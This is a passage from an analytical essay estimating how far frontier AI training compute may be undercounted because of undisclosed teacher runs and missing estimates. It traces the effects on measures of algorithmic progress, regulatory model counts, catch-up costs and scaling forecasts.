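A running maximum, which follows only the largest model to date, is more sensitive to hidden runs. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots one from Epoch's data up to August 2026 and warns that figures for recent and undisclosed models may change. A running maximum cannot fall, so a slowdown and a hidden run both appear as a flat line.

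It also tends to select overestimates. If two runs used the same compute, and outsiders estimated each with an independent error that stayed within a factor of 3 nine times in ten, the higher estimate would on average be about 1.5 times the true figure. This bias works against the undercount, and neither effect is visible in the chart.

### The record since mid-2025

Extrapolating the 5× trend gives a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, or 2.0 to 3.0 × 10²⁷ using the ends of Epoch's interval. The record was still Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the projected run was 4 to 6 times larger than the record.

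Starting the projection from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, gives a different result. Epoch AI tested its growth rates this way in 2024. For December 2023, growth of 4× a year gave 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 5× a year gave 8 × 10²⁵, while the largest model at the time, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. Extended to July 2026, the same rates give 1.5 × 10²⁷ and 5.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 3 and 11 times the compute of Grok 4. Even at the slower rate, something is missing from the record, but the two projections differ by a factor of about four.

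There are three explanations, and more than one may be true:

| Explanation | Largest run by July 2026 | What later evidence would show |
|---|---|---|
| Growth slowed | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Estimates for models released in 2026 come out near Grok 4 or below it, and the next record arrives in 2027 or later |
| Estimates are missing | 10²⁷ FLOP or more, for a model the public knows about | The record jumps once someone estimates the models of 2026, under their original release dates |
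| Companies hid large teachers | More than any known model | A gap remains after every known model has an estimate, until a company or regulator discloses the run |

The case for a slowdown rests on the two factors Epoch used to explain GPT-5, the chip shortage and the move to reasoning training. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that making a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic. He thought a hundredfold increase every three years might be possible, with capacity growing about fivefold a year. OpenAI's fleet has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years. Counting from GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI would have been ready for a model of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2026.

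A slowdown is also compatible with rising budgets. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. That year OpenAI released a flagship with a smaller final training run than the previous model, so the extra money went to something other than that run.

Capability kept improving during this period. Epoch AI finds that the leading score on its index of benchmark results has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If compute had stopped growing, all of the gain since July 2025 would have had to come from reasoning training and other methods. That is possible, but the continued gains make a complete standstill in compute less likely.

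Missing estimates are certainly part of the answer, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released models since then that have no figure. This is partly because Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate compute for reasoning models, whose scores may depend on compute in a different way. It also withheld a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because better algorithms would have made the estimate too high. The leading models of 2026 use reasoning training, so a closed one would get no estimate from benchmark scores even if its developer hid only its size.

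Hidden teachers are the hardest explanation to test and the least necessary. If Claude Mythos Preview used 10²⁷ FLOP, as Ryan Greenblatt guessed, this publicly known model would reduce the gap between Grok 4 and the trend from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2.5. The rest could come from a hidden run, a slowdown or a second known model larger than Mythos, possibly OpenAI's Spud. The distillation plan of Busbridge and colleagues, in which the teacher's run is about as large as the student's, is also evidence against a very large teacher.

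In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. At the end of 2025, the record had three: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. Hidden teachers would have to be very common to account for the seven missing models. A slowdown or a lack of compute estimates would reduce the number of models across the whole top of the list, which matches the record.

### A range for the undercount factor

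No one appears to have published a range for the undercount factor, so the range below is an original estimate. It compares the largest run that any company had finished by July 2026 with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate covers both hidden teachers and known models without a compute figure.

The upper rows start from the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the fleet kept growing fourfold a year, it averaged about 2.9 million between April and June 2026. The calculation assumes a 90-day run at 35% utilisation. That rate is unlikely to have changed much, since Epoch AI found that utilisation rose only about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with data. The calculation also assumes that no other company could make a larger run, which would be wrong if Google moved chips away from its cloud customers.

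| Assumption | Largest run (FLOP) | Undercount factor | Growth per year since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has beaten Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 3.4× |
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos is right | 10²⁷ | 2 | 3.8× |
| OpenAI put a third of its fleet into one run | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 | 4.4× |
| OpenAI put half of its fleet into one run | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 4.7× |

A third is about the middle of the estimates for GPT-4.5's share of the fleet. A run that used half the fleet would leave no compute for experiments, so the last row is an upper limit.

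Budgets give a similar ceiling. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research and the spending is even through the year, one quarter's research budget is $6.25 billion, which would buy 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP at $2.60 per chip-hour, a factor of 6. Epoch AI also cites reporting by The Information that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 5, but the money also had to pay for every other model Anthropic trained.

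OpenAI's past spending suggests a lower number. GPT-4.5's final run took about 8% of the company's research compute spending in 2024. The same share of a $25 billion research budget for 2026 is about $2 billion, which buys 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2.60 per chip-hour. This is close to Greenblatt's figure for Anthropic, although it is based on a different company and different data.

The evidence for the lower end is weak because the benchmark scores of recent models do not convert reliably into FLOP. Mythos may have used less compute than Grok 4, so a factor of 1 remains possible.

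Frontier training compute is plausibly undercounted by a factor of 1 to 5, with a best guess of about 2 and a ceiling of 6 to 8. These figures are judgements, not a statistical interval. Publicly known models account for most of the best guess. If Mythos used 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden teacher matters only if it was larger, and one that took a third of OpenAI's fleet would add a factor of 2.6. Undisclosed teachers alone therefore most likely add nothing.

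This changes the long-run growth rate only a little, as the last column of the table shows. From GPT-3 to July 2026, the compute used in the largest run grew 3.4× a year if no run had used more than Grok 4, and 4.7× a year at the ceiling. Growth over the last year is far less certain, and the estimates run from no growth to about 8×.

### Comparison with errors in single entries

The best guess for the undercount, a factor of 2, is smaller than the factor of 3 error that Epoch AI allows even for its "Confident" figures. With an error that large, the true compute of Grok 4, the record holder, could be anywhere between 1.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Estimates from benchmark scores have a similar error. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

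Individual compute estimates can be too high or too low, so their errors partly cancel. With 40 models spread over six years, independent errors of a factor of 3 would leave the fitted growth rate between 4.5× and 5.5× a year. Errors of a factor of 10 would leave it between 4.1× and 6.2×, a range about as wide as Epoch's published interval. Undercounting always lowers the estimates and is concentrated in the latest models, so adding more entries does not average it away.

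### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. Epoch AI puts existing estimates between 1.8× and 5.3× a year. If the newer model learned from a hidden teacher, its recorded compute leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so the saving looks larger than it is.

Suppose a model with a recorded 10²⁴ FLOP performs as well as one from a year earlier that used 10²⁵, an apparent tenfold saving. If its developer followed the plan of Busbridge and colleagues and split the compute equally between training the teacher, running it and training the student, the total was 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the saving was about 3.3-fold. Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the compute behind each released model, so a hidden teacher can bias them even when it is far below the frontier, as in this example.

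The bias disappears if the older model had a teacher of the same relative size, because both figures are then too low by a factor of 3. It reverses if only the older model had a teacher. As with the frontier, the bias comes from a change in practice between the two dates. Distillation has become more common, so the usual error is probably to overstate progress.

If recorded compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, models improve as fast as if compute alone had grown 15×. Compute growth then accounts for about 59% of the gain on a log scale, near the two-thirds that Epoch AI estimated for language models over the previous decade. If the 15× is right but compute, including hidden runs, actually grew 8.7× a year, algorithms would have contributed only 1.7×, and compute's share would be 80%. A company that could no longer buy more chips would then slow down much more than the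 published estimates imply.

That is an extreme case, since it assumes that the undercount rises steadily and that all of the teacher's compute carries over to the product. The second assumption is unlikely to hold because of the capacity gap between a strong teacher and a small student. Distillation is also algorithmic progress in one sense, because it saves compute for a developer that already owns a teacher or can download one.

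### Counts of models above a threshold

Hidden teachers change the count of large models much less than they change the size of the largest one. Each teacher adds only one model to the count and doesn't affect whether its students are included. Uncertainty about known models matters more. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and names 22 others that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out, so the count could be up to two-thirds higher even without any hidden models.

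Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its cautious and aggressive figures for 2027 are 10 and 80. Including notable models that have no compute figure would raise its extrapolation of all notable models from 61 to 88 in 2025, but only from 140 to 155 in 2030, because the number of models with a figure has grown faster. Epoch considered this difference small compared with the spread between its scenarios. It attributes the slight fall since 2021 in notable models with known compute mostly to gaps in the data.

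*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning project the world's total AI compute, assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% afterwards, and divide that among models of different sizes as in past years. They fitted these shares to data up to 2023, leaving out 2024 because entries reach the dataset some months after release. They also expect their median forecasts to be too low, since Epoch's notability criteria miss many models, especially those far below the frontier.

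This method counts hidden teachers in the 60% of compute that doesn't go to released models, along with research experiments and synthetic data. If a quarter of the compute that Kumar and Manning assign to released models went to hidden teachers instead, each released model would use a quarter less training compute than they forecast. Their forecast has roughly the same number of models in each tenfold range of training compute, about 15 a year near the top, so about two fewer models a year would pass any fixed threshold.

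A threshold defined relative to the largest run is more sensitive to hidden runs. Kumar and Manning also count models within a factor of 10 of the largest run to date, and find a stable 14 to 16 a year. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and seven recorded models reach it, two of them barely. If someone had secretly trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP and only four models would qualify, including the secret one. A regulator using such a rule would then unknowingly cover models that should be exempt.

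The EU's threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the European Commission had not committed to raising it. The EU also counts the compute used to generate private training data, so estimates of the number of models above the threshold are likely too low if they are based on Epoch's dataset.

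### The cost of catching up

A rival that uses a leading model's recorded compute to estimate the cost of matching it will budget too little if the model had a hidden teacher and the rival has none. For the invented student in the first section, the recorded 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $10 million at $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation. Training the teacher, running it and training the student costs about $140 million, so the rival would budget about one-fourteenth of what it needs.

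If a developer trying to catch up can learn from an openly available model such as DeepSeek-R1, the low figure may be closer to the truth. The compute it needs then depends on the quality of the best available teacher, which is not in the compute record.

Epoch AI argues that ideas spreading from leading companies probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A follower that could copy every innovation on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for its own training run. If leaders have hidden runs, the compute gap is wider than it looks, which strengthens the argument. But some followers come close to the leaders on benchmarks. A wider gap would mean that, compared with what Epoch supposes, compute matters less for keeping up or distillation from the leaders' models helps more.

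### Forecasts of scaling

Undercounting compute by a constant factor shifts forecast dates but doesn't change the growth rate. If compute grows 5× a year, an undercount by a factor of 2 means that milestones arrive about five months earlier than forecast, and a factor of 5 means a year earlier. The error from a mistaken growth rate increases over time. If compute grows 8.7× a year but a forecaster assumes 5×, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 5 after three years.

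Hidden runs also affect how long growth can last. Epoch AI expects growth in computing capacity to slow as larger projects take longer to build, but thinks developers could keep training compute growing at 5× a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. How long they can do so depends on how large that share already is. A 90-day run of Grok 4's size would have taken about 6% of OpenAI's fleet in spring 2026. If the company's fleet grew 3× a year, as the world's stock of chips does, training runs could grow 5× a year for about four years before one run needed half the fleet. If a hidden run already used a third of the fleet, the same growth could last only about ten months.

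The expected limit on run length has a similar weakness. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, based on models with known training times. A hidden teacher has no recorded training time, and a company that plans to release only the student may be willing to let the teacher train for longer. If so, runs are already closer to the limit than the data suggest.

For forecasts that reach 2030, an undercount by a factor of 2 or even 8 is small next to the uncertainty about spending. Epoch AI projects model counts under scenarios in which the largest training cluster in 2030 costs anywhere from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a 33-fold range.
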